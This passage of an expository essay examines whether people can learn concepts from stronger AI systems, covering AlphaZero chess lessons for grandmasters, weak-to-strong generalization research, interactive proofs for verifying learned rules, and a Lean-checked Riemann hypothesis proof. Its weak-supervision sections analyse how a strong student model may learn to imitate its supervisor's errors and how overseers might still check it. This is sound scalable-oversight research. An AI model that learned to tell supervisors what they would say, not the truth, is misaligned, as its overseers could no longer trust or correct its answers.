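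The researchers found it hard to say what this puzzle had in common with the others for the same concept. Their best description was that the plans exploit an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. They warned that this description might not capture the whole idea. If the player did learn the concept, they learned it from examples that nobody could fully summarise.

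Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Its standard error of 0.12 would make chance a very unlikely explanation, but that figure seems too small. Scores can only change by whole puzzles, so eight gains, three ties and two losses with a net gain of 11 puzzles imply a standard error of at least 0.32. A cruder test uses only the direction of the changes. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to two would happen about 11 per cent of the time.

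The study had no control group of grandmasters, so even a reliable gain would have several possible explanations. The players might have improved with practice, or the second set of puzzles might have been easier for them. Schut and colleagues also acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general, although they think players of this level are less susceptible to that. The test could not rule out this priming, because every puzzle was a prototype of one of AlphaZero's concepts and the correct answer was always AlphaZero's move. A player who had only become more suspicious of natural moves could have scored higher. They call the human study preliminary and a proof of concept.

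### How human concepts fare inside a chess network

The grandmasters might have learned AlphaZero's concepts more easily if those concepts were combinations of ones they already had. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human concepts can be predicted accurately from the activity of AlphaZero's trained network, although it was not trained on human games.

Human and machine concepts may overlap less in a network's later layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different network, which plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They trained simple classifiers to tell from its internal activity whether a position illustrated one of six human concepts, such as control of the centre or a well-placed knight. In the early layers, the best method was right about 80 to 85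 per cent of the time. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had typically fallen to between 50 and 65 per cent, where random guessing would score 50.

Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the representations that win games diverge from human thinking. Their results could also arise because the last layers only have to produce a move, so they may discard information that earlier layers have already used, or store it in a form that these classifiers cannot detect. The study compares layers within one network rather than networks of different strengths, so it does not show that stronger players' concepts are less human.

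They also tested the classifiers on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, which makes memorized openings useless. The abstract reports that accuracy dropped by 10 to 20 per cent, but the drops in the paper's results range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points and average 7.6. The classifiers depend partly on familiar positions, but less than the abstract suggests.

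If AlphaZero's network follows the same pattern, Schut and colleagues took their concepts from the layers that have least in common with human thinking. It makes sense to look for new concepts there, but they would be difficult to teach.

### Learning from machines in larger groups

Better-controlled evidence comes from a much simpler task. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 1,155 people collected points by making ten moves through a network, where each connection added or removed points. The best strategy was to accept losses at first to reach connections worth 400 points each. A program discovered this strategy after training on 1,000 networks. People tended to avoid the early losses and so never found the 400-point connections.

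The researchers formed 30 groups, each with five generations of eight players. In 15 groups, three of the first-generation players were machines. Players in later generations chose someone from the previous generation to learn from, knowing only how well each candidate had scored. They watched and copied that player's moves on four networks, tried the same networks themselves, and then had to solve new ones.

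In the groups without machines, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In all 15 mixed groups, at least one person learned it from the machines, and in nine of those groups people were still using it in the last generation. Because every network was different, players could not have succeeded by memorizing moves. In each later generation of the mixed groups, about 30 to 50 per cent of players mentioned accepting losses when they described their approach.

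This experiment has the control group that the chess study lacked, but the strategy was deliberately easy to learn. Everyone can represent the concept "accept losses now for larger gains later", but people ranked it too low to try it, so a few demonstrations were enough. The result shows that machines can teach people an idea they would rarely find for themselves, but not how well people would learn one they struggle to represent.

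*Computers and chess masters*, a review, describes research in which the quality of Go players' decisions was stable until a free AI program came out in early 2017. It then rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by two points in less than two years, with larger gains among younger players. Players serving in the Korean army had no access to the program, which made them something close to a control group outside the laboratory. They did not improve significantly, while their peers did. A general improvement in the game is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the soldiers may also have had less time to practise.

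### Passing on what experts know

Machines can also help people teach each other. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) studied how tutors respond when a child makes a mistake in mathematics. The researchers gave GPT-4o 320 conversations that included an expert teacher's response and asked it to write down the steps such experts follow. The alternative to GPT-4o's steps was a three-step guide that earlier researchers had developed by interviewing four expert tutors.

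The novices were adults in the United States, recruited online, who had no experience of tutoring mathematics. Each studied one of the guides or none, then wrote responses to five mistakes. Each condition had 85 to 99 people. GPT-4o scored the responses from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for how caring they were, and the researchers compared the average with the score for an expert's response to the same mistake. Novices without a guide scored 0.84 points below the experts. Those with the interview-based guide scored 0.43 below, and those with the guide based on conversations scored 0.09 above, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

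Novices who used a guide that GPT-4o wrote without seeing any conversations scored 0.48 points below the experts, so the improvement came from the examples of expert behaviour. But the conversation-based guide was significantly better than the interview-based one only on caring. It told novices to acknowledge the student's effort and finish with encouragement, whereas the interview-based guide listed encouragement among many options. Its advantage may therefore come from one or two pieces of advice that the scoring rewarded. The study did not measure whether children learned more from the responses.

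Human experts already had this know-how, and GPT-4o put it into words that novices could use. For concepts in M − H, a language model would have to put a machine's behaviour into words, and the result might include steps that no novice could carry out.

### Choosing what to compare

A better test of the grandmasters would randomly assign strong players to at least two groups. One group would study prototypes of a concept, along with AlphaZero's moves. The other would spend the same amount of time on random positions from AlphaZero's games, also with its moves, like the comparison Schut and colleagues used for the AI student. Both groups would then get the same new puzzles. If the first group did better, practice and general exposure to AlphaZero's style could not easily explain the difference.

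The new puzzles should include some where the natural move is best. Otherwise, the test cannot distinguish players who know when the concept applies from players who have simply started to prefer strange moves.

Tests of lessons that include explanations also need a comparison with empty explanations, to separate the effect of the information from the effect of receiving any explanation. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, argue that people will be more satisfied with almost any explanation than with none. In their experiment on two basic chess tactics, a program showed all participants its recommended moves when they made mistakes in practice. One group got no explanations and another got informative ones, such as that a pawn attacks the king and rook at once. A third got empty ones, such as that the move is "the most advantageous". All three groups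 then attempted five test puzzles.

The learners must also take the test without the machine. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people played a board game in which they tried to hold as many of 64 discs as possible. People with an AI assistant finished with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for people without one. When both groups then played unassisted, their results did not reliably differ. Among people who had used the assistant, those who did best with its help tended to do worse without it.

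### How many questions to ask

If the examiner knows that the learner's rule belongs to a certain class, a teaching set is also a complete exam. For example, a learner that uses a cut-off must have it at 618 if it labels item 617 as 0 and item 618 as 1. No shorter exam would work, because some wrong concept also gets full marks on any set of questions that is not a teaching set.

An exam can be much longer than the lesson it tests. One example can teach "no part is faulty" to a learner who trusts the teacher to be helpful, but the examiner has to ask about all 1,000 parts, because the learner might think that any part the examiner skips is faulty.

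With people, the examiner rarely knows the class. Someone who has memorized the labels of items 617 and 618 and guesses the rest would also pass the two-question exam. The alternative is to ask about randomly chosen items and settle for showing that the error rate is low. A learner with an error rate of 1 per cent has a chance of 0.99 to the power 299, or just under 5 per cent, of answering 299 independent random questions without a mistake. If the learner gets 299 questions right in a row, the examiner can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that its error rate is below 1 per cent. The number depends on the error rate to rule out, not on the complexity of the concept:

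| Error rate to rule out | Questions needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

An exam that allows no mistakes will fail many good learners. The learner that places the cut-off at 620 mislabels two items in 1,000, yet it has a 45 per cent chance of making at least one mistake in 299 questions. If the examiner allows one mistake, the exam must have 473 questions to give the same assurance, and this learner's chance of failing drops to 24 per cent.

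Exams this long are impractical when a grandmaster needs a long time to analyse each puzzle. Even a perfect score on 12 puzzles would show only that the error rate was below 22 per cent.

The questions must also come from the situations where the learner will use the concept, but random sampling can miss the important cases. Suppose a move like AlphaGo's move 37 is right in one position out of 10,000. A random sample of 299 positions has only a 3 per cent chance of including one, so a player who never considers the move will almost certainly pass. The examiner should therefore sample separately from positions where the concept applies and positions where it does not, and report an error rate for each.

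Showing that a lesson helped takes fewer questions than showing that the learner has mastered the concept. Suppose that 40 per cent of answers are right without the lesson and 60 per cent with it. The usual formula for the number of answers needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 × √(2*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.84 × √(*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)))² / (*p₂* − *p₁*)²,

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates and *p* is their average. The value 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 per cent, and 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. With rates of 0.4 and 0.6, the formula gives 97 answers per group. For a rise from 25 to 47 per cent, as in the grandmasters' total, it gives 74. Schut and colleagues had 52 answers before the lesson and 51 after it.

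The formula assumes the answers are independent, but answers from the same person are usually correlated. If each person answers *m* questions and the correlation between their answers is *r*, the number of answers needed rises by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*. With 12 questions each and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 2.1, so each group needs about 204 answers, from 17 people. Adding more questions per person helps less and less, because the extra answers give more information about those people but not about how others would respond to the lesson.

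Schut and colleagues chose players of world-championship strength because they suspected that only people at the frontier of human knowledge could learn these concepts. Finding 34 such players is hardly possible, so a larger study would have to include weaker ones. If the weaker players failed to learn a concept, a champion might still be able to learn it.

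## Weak supervisors and strong students

When people cannot learn a strong model's concept, they can still try to get the model to use it for them. They label examples as well as they can and train the model on those labels. The stronger party is now the learner, so researchers call the labeller the *supervisor* and the model the *student*. If the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor, researchers call this *weak-to-strong generalization*.

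### Selecting a concept the student already has

In preference-based teaching, the labels only have to rule out the concepts that the student ranks above the target. Suppose the student ranks the target fifth among the concepts it might apply to some questions. Each of the four concepts ranked higher mislabels at least one question, so the teacher needs at most four correct labels. This number doesn't depend on how complex the target is, because the student already has the concept.

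Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) argued in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a supervisor does not have to teach a strong model new abilities, only to bring out what the model already knows. In one test, the largest models did about as well on many tasks when given five correctly labelled examples in the prompt as when trained on correct labels.

The argument depends on correct labels for the questions where the rules differ, and a weak supervisor may get exactly those questions wrong.

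### Ten thousand questions

Suppose a supervisor labels 10,000 questions and gets 9,000 right. A student trained on these labels could learn to give the true answer or the answer the supervisor would give. These two rules agree on the 9,000 questions the supervisor got right, so those labels cannot distinguish them. On the other 1,000, every label matches the supervisor's answer and not the true one, so the rule of predicting the supervisor fits the full set of labels better.

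A student that discards every rule that conflicts with a label will discard the correct rule at the first incorrect label. If the labels come in random order, the chance that the student still has the correct rule is 35 per cent after 10 labels and 0.5 per cent after 50.

A student that allows for mistakes has a better chance. Say it assumes that a supervisor trying to report the truth gets each label wrong with a probability of 10 per cent. On average, each label then favours "what the supervisor would say" by

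−0.9 × log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 × log₂ 0.1 = 0.47 bits.

That adds up to 47 bits after 100 labels and about 4,690 bits after all 10,000. The student will learn the truth only if it initially favored the truth by more than that. If it favors rules with short descriptions, for example, the description of "what the supervisor would say" must be at least 4,690 bits longer than the description of the truth.

Whether it does depends on the supervisor's mistakes. If they have no pattern, specifying which 1,000 of the 10,000 labels are wrong takes about 4,684 bits, which cancels almost the whole advantage. But if the supervisor believes every answer that sounds confident, its mistakes may take only a few hundred bits to describe. The student will then learn them, and more labels from the same supervisor will favor imitation even more.

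This argument is an inference. The counts follow from how the two rules are defined, but a neural network does not keep a list of rules and weigh them, so the number of bits is at best a rough guide to real training. It is safer to draw the less precise conclusion that the labels alone never favour the truth over imitation, so success depends on which rule the student tends to learn. Testing the student on fresh labels from the same supervisor would not reveal a failure, because a perfect imitator would score 100 per cent and a student that had learned the truth would score 90.

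### The experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used small language models in place of human supervisors. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on the results. They also trained the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure of success was the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

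If the supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student 70 and the ceiling is 80, the PGR is 0.5.

The tasks were 22 language datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which of several chatbot answers people would prefer. Students beat their supervisors in almost every case, but the margin varied widely. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, the PGR on the language tasks was typically about 0.5. On the chatbot answers it was usually about 0.1, and on chess it was close to zero with the weakest supervisors.

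The students picked up some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen all the labels once. On the language tasks, stopping training at the best moment would have raised the PGR by 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones. In a separate test with artificial supervisors, students did better when the mistakes were harder to imitate, as the description-length argument suggests.

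Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, but it slightly reduced the accuracy of smaller students. The reward gives the student's initial predictions more weight relative to the labels, so it can help only where those predictions are right.

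Training on weak labels can also make a concept clearer in the student's internal activity than in its answers. Burns and colleagues trained linear classifiers, with correct labels, to read the answers from a large student model's internal activity, and these were right 72 per cent of the time. After the model had been trained on weak labels, classifiers of the same kind were right 78 per cent of the time, clearly more often than the model's own answers. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82 per cent.

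Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why these results may be too optimistic. First, their student models had never learned to predict what small language models say, whereas a future model trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what people say. It may therefore be much more likely to learn to give the answers its human supervisor would give. Second, the students' pretraining data probably included human discussions of many of the tasks. A concept that no human has written about might be harder to bring out.

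### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

A student can improve on its supervisor because it cannot copy some of the supervisor's mistakes. Suppose the correct answer to each of two questions is 20, and the student can only give the same answer to both. The supervisor answers 18 and 24, and the student gets as close as it can to those answers by giving 21 twice. The supervisor's mean squared error is (4 + 16)/2 = 10, and the student's is 1. The mean squared difference between their answers is (9 + 9)/2 = 9, which equals the reduction in error.

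Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − disagreement.

The theorem holds under three conditions. The student's class must contain the truth, it must contain every weighted average of any two of its rules, and training must find the rule in the class that comes closest to the supervisor's answers. The supervisor can follow any rule.

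In the example, the student loses the spread between 18 and 24 but keeps the part of the error that both answers share. A student that could answer each question separately would have copied 18 and 24, so it would neither disagree with the supervisor nor improve on it. In the case of the 10,000 questions, the theorem does not guarantee any gain if the student can represent "what the supervisor would say", because that rule is then the closest match to the supervisor's answers.

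Charikar and colleagues tested the formula on predicting physical properties of molecules, such as solubility, with a 12-layer student and two-layer supervisors. The gains closely followed the disagreement. On one dataset, they compared eight students, each with a different supervisor, by subtracting the disagreement from the supervisor's error. The student with the lowest result had the smallest error, 1.07, while the others had errors between 1.12 and 1.24. However, all eight students had larger errors than the formula allowed, which for the best student was at most 0.90, so the conditions of the theorem cannot have held exactly.

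Using the formula also requires knowing the supervisor's true error, which can't be measured without some correct answers. Disagreement alone doesn't show whether the student is better than the supervisor. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, making the better model the supervisor, the disagreement matched how much worse the student did.

Later work has relaxed the conditions. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classification. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) no longer requires the class to contain the truth or every average, but its inequality has an extra error term. This term disappears when the student's answers match the average answers of all the supervisors that could have led to that student. This suggests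 training on the combined labels of several supervisors so that their individual mistakes partly cancel out, though mistakes they all share would remain.

### Stopping before the student copies everything

A student that disagrees with its supervisor on only 2 per cent of questions can be at most 2 percentage points more accurate. If the supervisor is 90 per cent accurate, the student must disagree with it on at least 9 per cent of questions to reach 99 per cent. Yao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence*, proved a similar limit for a broad family of error measures used in training. The difference between the student's error and the supervisor's is at most on the order of the square root of their disagreement. If the student gets unlimited labels from the supervisor and fits them perfectly, its performance converges to the supervisor's.

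Yao and colleagues therefore recommend stopping training early, while some disagreement remains. This works if the student learns the truth sooner than it learns the supervisor's mistakes. Wu and colleagues found that in linear regression, the student copies the supervisor's errors in the directions it has already learned but strongly dampens them in the directions it has not. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three advantages that existing theories give the student: early stopping, greater capacity, and stronger or different regularization (penalties that favour simple rules).

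Even under good conditions, the student's gain over its supervisor has a limit. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, studied two-layer networks in which only the second layer learns. For one simple kind of target, the student's error is proportional to the square of the supervisor's, so reducing the supervisor's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. This rate matches a known lower bound, so no student of this type can improve faster. With other targets or stopping times, the gain can be smaller or absent.

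### Correcting the labels first

The student could improve the weak labels before training on them. In *label refinement*, the strong model sees some of the supervisor's labelled examples and then relabels the questions.

Suppose the model can answer carefully or carelessly, and the supervisor's examples are meant to elicit careful answers. If the model infers this correctly 90 per cent of the time, one in ten of its refined labels will come from answering carelessly, however many questions it relabels.

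Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, proved that this problem is general in models of this kind, where training is supposed to change only how often the model uses each way of answering. A method is *consistent* if its answers converge to the correct ones as the amount of data grows. Neither label refinement nor direct training on weak labels is consistent here, but Somerstep and colleagues found a method that is, which infers the right proportions from the mixed data. The weak labels and the model's original behaviour therefore together contain enough information to recover those proportions, but the usual methods fail to extract it. The consistent method relies on idealised assumptions, and its designers say it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

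This is compatible with the theorem by Charikar and colleagues, which guarantees that the student will improve on the supervisor but not that it will reach the truth.

### Learning which labels to trust

Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of its labels is correct. They then trained the student only on the labels the network scored highest. The table compares this with training on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and with training on correct labels. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

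| Task and student | Supervisor | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, Qwen3-14B | 52.6 | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| General knowledge, OLMo2-13B | 43.1 | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 4.3 | 18.9 | 26.0 | 26.6 | 27.4 |
| Chess puzzles, Qwen3-14B | 6.9 | 0.0 | 38.1 | 44.1 | 39.9 |
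| Chess puzzles, OLMo2-13B | 28.5 | 0.0 | 38.3 | 41.5 | 54.5 |

In four of the five rows, trusted weak labels did about as well as correct ones or better. Uzunoğlu and colleagues measure progress from the student's starting point, whereas PGR measures it from the supervisor's score, so their standard is stricter when the student starts ahead of its supervisor. The mathematics student would have had a PGR of 0.63 before any training because it was already much better than its supervisor. In chess, where the students started at zero, their standard is more lenient. The OLMo2-13B student recovered 76 per cent of the possible improvement by that standard, but its PGR was 0.5.

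The mathematics results also suggest that the labels mostly brought out an ability the student already had. The student reached 26.0 per cent with randomly chosen labels from a supervisor that scored 4.3 per cent, and 26.8 per cent with labels the student had produced itself.

In chess, Uzunoğlu and colleagues also built a chain in which each trained student supervised a larger one. The last student solved 48.2 per cent of the puzzles, compared with 40.0 per cent for the same model trained on correct labels. The choice of puzzles contributed more to this gain than the moves used as labels. About 5 per cent of the trusted moves differed from the official solutions, and many of these were at least as strong, but replacing them with the official moves lowered the score of a 14-billion-parameter student only from 44.1 to 43.6 per cent.

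In the example of the 10,000 questions, a filter that cut the share of wrong labels from 10 to 2 per cent would reduce the advantage of imitation from 0.47 to 0.14 bits per label, but imitation would still have the advantage. The filter also depends on correct labels from elsewhere. For mathematics, these came from an easier set of problems, and for chess, from another part of the same puzzle collection. A filter trained on one format, such as multiple-choice questions, worked less well on another.

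Correct labels can also affect results in less obvious ways. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent a week tuning four earlier methods for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97. Many of their methods used the student's existing knowledge. One rewarded the student for giving the same verdict when the order of the two answers was swapped. But the copies could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive scores based on the correct labels, and people supervising a superhuman model would not have such scores.

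The methods carried over only partly to other tasks. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, while the second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics and made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. They think the model's own predictions, at least as they had elicited them, were too weak a signal to correct the labels.

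### Choosing among supervisors

A less accurate supervisor can produce a more accurate student. Suppose a second supervisor answers 22 to both of the questions whose correct answer is 20. Its squared error is 4, much lower than the first supervisor's 10. But the student can copy these answers exactly, so its error is also 4, compared with 1 when it learned from the first supervisor.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, proved that for linear students, a supervisor's value depends on what remains of its errors after the student has learned from them. In one of their examples, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in both of two cases, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student can do worse than its supervisors because it also has its own approximation floor.

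We cannot tell from unlabelled questions which supervisor is better. If the correct answer to both questions were 23 instead of 20, the student would have an error of 4 with the first supervisor and 1 with the second, so the second would be better. But the supervisors and the student would still give the same answers. Knowing the correct answer to one question is enough to tell the two situations apart.

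Correct answers generally contain noise, so more of them are needed, but the number depends on how many supervisors there are, not on how many features the student uses. With *m* supervisors and *n* correct answers, the expected extra error from weighting the supervisors imperfectly is at most *v*²(*m* − 1)/*n*, where *v*² is an upper limit on the average squared size of the answers. For five supervisors and 400 correct answers, that is 1 per cent of *v*².

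Li and Cai tested their theory only on simulated data. The correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.34 when the supervisors' errors had a structure that the student could partly filter out, and 0.70 when they didn't. Nobody has yet measured how often this effect matters for real language models.

### Can a supervisor select a concept it cannot hold?

The hallway lamp shows how this could work. The lamp is lit when exactly one of two switches is up, but the supervisor can represent only linear rules and uses the rule that the lamp is lit when at least one is up. The student chooses among four rules: the lamp is never lit, or it is lit when both switches are up, when at least one is, or when exactly one is. The supervisor labels the three cases it gets right, which rules out the first two rules. If the student favors "exactly one" over "at least one", it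 adopts a concept that its supervisor cannot represent. But if the supervisor also labels the case with both switches up, that label is wrong and rules out the intended concept.

A supervisor that follows a fixed rule can therefore eliminate many rival concepts but never its own rule, which fits every label it gives. This is again an inference from the definitions. To reject the supervisor's rule in favor of the true concept, the student needs a bias toward the true concept, an inability to represent the supervisor's mistakes, or information that the supervisor does not have.

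A little such information can be enough. If the student treats a label as certain, one correct label on any of the 1,000 disputed questions rules out "what the supervisor would say". A random sample of 29 of the 10,000 questions has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one disputed question. But correct labels are hard to get for questions that the supervisor cannot answer. In some fields, they can come from a source other than the supervisor's judgement. No Go player could reliably have labelled moves like move 37, but the results of many games show which moves tend to win. Similarly, a proof checker can confirm a theorem that no mathematician could have proved.

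Even when the student learns the concept, its supervisor still lacks it. In the hallway lamp example, the supervisor would still mark the student's correct answer for two raised switches as a mistake, unless it could check that answer.

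## Checking an answer without understanding it

The supervisor of the hallway lamp marked a correct answer as a mistake because it could not check the answer. But people can sometimes check an answer without having the concept behind it. Suppose two pebbles seem identical to one person, the *verifier*, and another person, the *prover*, says they differ. The verifier holds up one pebble in each hand, moves both hands out of sight, flips a coin to decide whether to swap the pebbles, and shows them again. The prover has to say whether they changed places. A prover who cannot tell the pebbles apart will be right half the time, and so has about a one in a million chance of giving 20 right answers in a row. After 20 right answers, the verifier can be almost certain that the pebbles differ without knowing how they differ.

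This is a *zero-knowledge proof*, an idea that Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in 1985. Such a proof has to meet three conditions:

- If the statement is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier.
- If the statement is false, no prover can convince the verifier, except with a very small probability.
- The verifier sees nothing that it could not have produced alone.

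The pebble test meets the last condition because the verifier already knows whether the pebbles changed places, so the verifier could have written down all 20 right answers without a prover.

In 1986 Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a zero-knowledge proof exists for any statement that has an ordinary proof a computer can check in reasonable time. A company could in principle convince others that it had a proof of a famous conjecture without revealing any of the proof. The company and its audience would only have to agree on the exact statement being proved.

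Zero-knowledge proofs are a special case of *interactive proofs*, in which a verifier with limited computing power questions a more powerful prover who may be lying. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) mentions a theorem about interactive proofs, IP = PSPACE. For a version of Go in which every game must end within a reasonable number of moves, the theorem implies that an all-powerful prover could convince a limited verifier that a move wins. The verifier would ask a manageable number of random questions instead of going through every continuation. But no Go program can work out perfect play, so none could answer the questions about move 37.

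A statistical check of move 37 is more practical. Programs could play many games from that position, half with move 37 and half with the move a professional would have chosen. If move 37 raised the chance of winning from 50 to 55 per cent, playing about 1,600 games with each move would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. The result would apply only to players like those programs, and it would not help anyone find the next such move.

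### Checking a learned rule

Goldwasser, Guy Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff applied interactive proofs to machine learning in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2021). In their model, *PAC* ("probably approximately correct") *verification*, the prover supplies a rule and the verifier decides whether it is close to the best rule in some class. The verifier can draw random labelled examples, ideally fewer than it would need to learn the rule alone.

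The verifier can test a rule on random questions to measure how often it is wrong, as in an exam for a human learner. It is harder to show that no other rule in the class would do much better.

Suppose the labels on the row of 1,000 items contain mistakes, so that no cut-off fits them all. The prover recommends the cut-off at 618 and reports that 3 per cent of the items come before 618 but have label 1, and another 3 per cent come from 618 onwards but have label 0, for a total error of 6 per cent. Any lower cut-off also gives label 1 to everything from 618 onwards, so it gets at least the second 3 per cent wrong. Any higher cut-off gets at least the first 3 per cent wrong. Every cut-off therefore has an error of at least 3 per cent, so the recommended one has at most twice the error of the best. The verifier only has to estimate the two percentages to check this.

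With a single row, checking saves few examples because a cut-off is already easy to learn. Goldwasser and colleagues found a large saving for a class of rules with *d* separate rows, each with its own cut-off. Learning such a rule takes a number of examples proportional to *d*, while checking it takes on the order of √*d*, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The saving arises because the verifier can test the prover's figures as a whole without estimating each one. Estimating how often each side of a 10,000-sided die comes up would take at least tens of thousands of rolls. But someone testing only whether the die is fair can count repeats. In 300 rolls, a fair die produces four or five matching pairs on average, while a die that lands on only a quarter of its sides produces about 18. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) shows that PAC verification is closely related to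 this kind of test.

Goldwasser and colleagues also found a class for which checking takes almost as many examples as learning. Saachi Mutreja and Shafer proved in 2023 that checking always takes at least on the order of √*d* random examples. The verifier also needs an agreed class of rules, an agreed tolerance for error, and correct labels from the situations where people will use the rule. A weak supervisor who mislabels the difficult questions cannot supply those labels.

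A second prover can greatly reduce the number of correct labels needed. *Refereed Learning* (2025) considers a verifier with two competing provers, of whom only one is honest. Suppose they disagree about how many of a program's 1,000 answers are wrong. The verifier asks each prover how many mistakes are in each half. Their figures must differ for at least one half, so the verifier picks that half and splits it again. After at most ten rounds, the provers disagree about a single answer, and one correct label is enough to show which prover is lying. This works only if at least one prover is honest and knows all the correct labels.

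### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, implies that the prime numbers never stray far from their expected distribution. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He published it only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof had 175,187 files and about 17 million lines, with no readable explanation of the argument.

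On 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that a claimed proof of the hypothesis had passed four checks. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had listed these eight days earlier as questions to ask about any such proof: whether the code runs without errors, whether the theorem as written in Lean is the one mathematicians have in mind, whether the code really establishes that theorem, and whether it takes advantage of a bug in Lean. Several checking programs, written independently and in different programming languages, had accepted the proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can never accept a false proof.

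The fastest of these checkers took less than four minutes on a computer running 64 threads (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). A person who spent ten seconds on each line, eight hours a day, would need 16 years. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier without revealing the argument. Alpöge published every step, but mathematicians still had to rely on the checkers for the result because they could not understand the argument.

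No checker can confirm that the theorem is the one people had in mind, so somebody has to read the statement. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through the Lean statement of the Riemann hypothesis clause by clause. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, ζ, which assigns a value to each complex number *s* except 1. The Lean statement is that if ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of *s* is ½. Without the exception for negative even numbers, the statement would be false, because ζ(−2) is 0.

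David Loeffler's first version of the statement did not exclude 1, and two other mathematicians noticed the problem. Every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Lean's ζ has an arbitrary value at 1. If that value had been 0, the statement would have been trivially false, but it is about −0.977, so the omission did no harm. Loeffler and Michael Stoll describe their work on these definitions in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). The experts could vet the statement because it was so short. The whole proof has almost a million times as many lines as the statements that a person must read.

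The communities certified only the Riemann hypothesis. The release also contains a proof of a more general version, for a family of related functions. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that this second proof passed the same kinds of check.

A readable proof can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's release, Vakil (*Hurried Announcement*, 2026) posted a draft proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been examining it for months, and it had looked good so far. Within about eight hours, several people using AI models had reported problems, according to Torres. McBurnett (*After the heroes*, 2026) describes how about 90 people and their AI agents then translated the 940-page draft into Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed and a crucial step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis.

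### A shorter proof and four page counts

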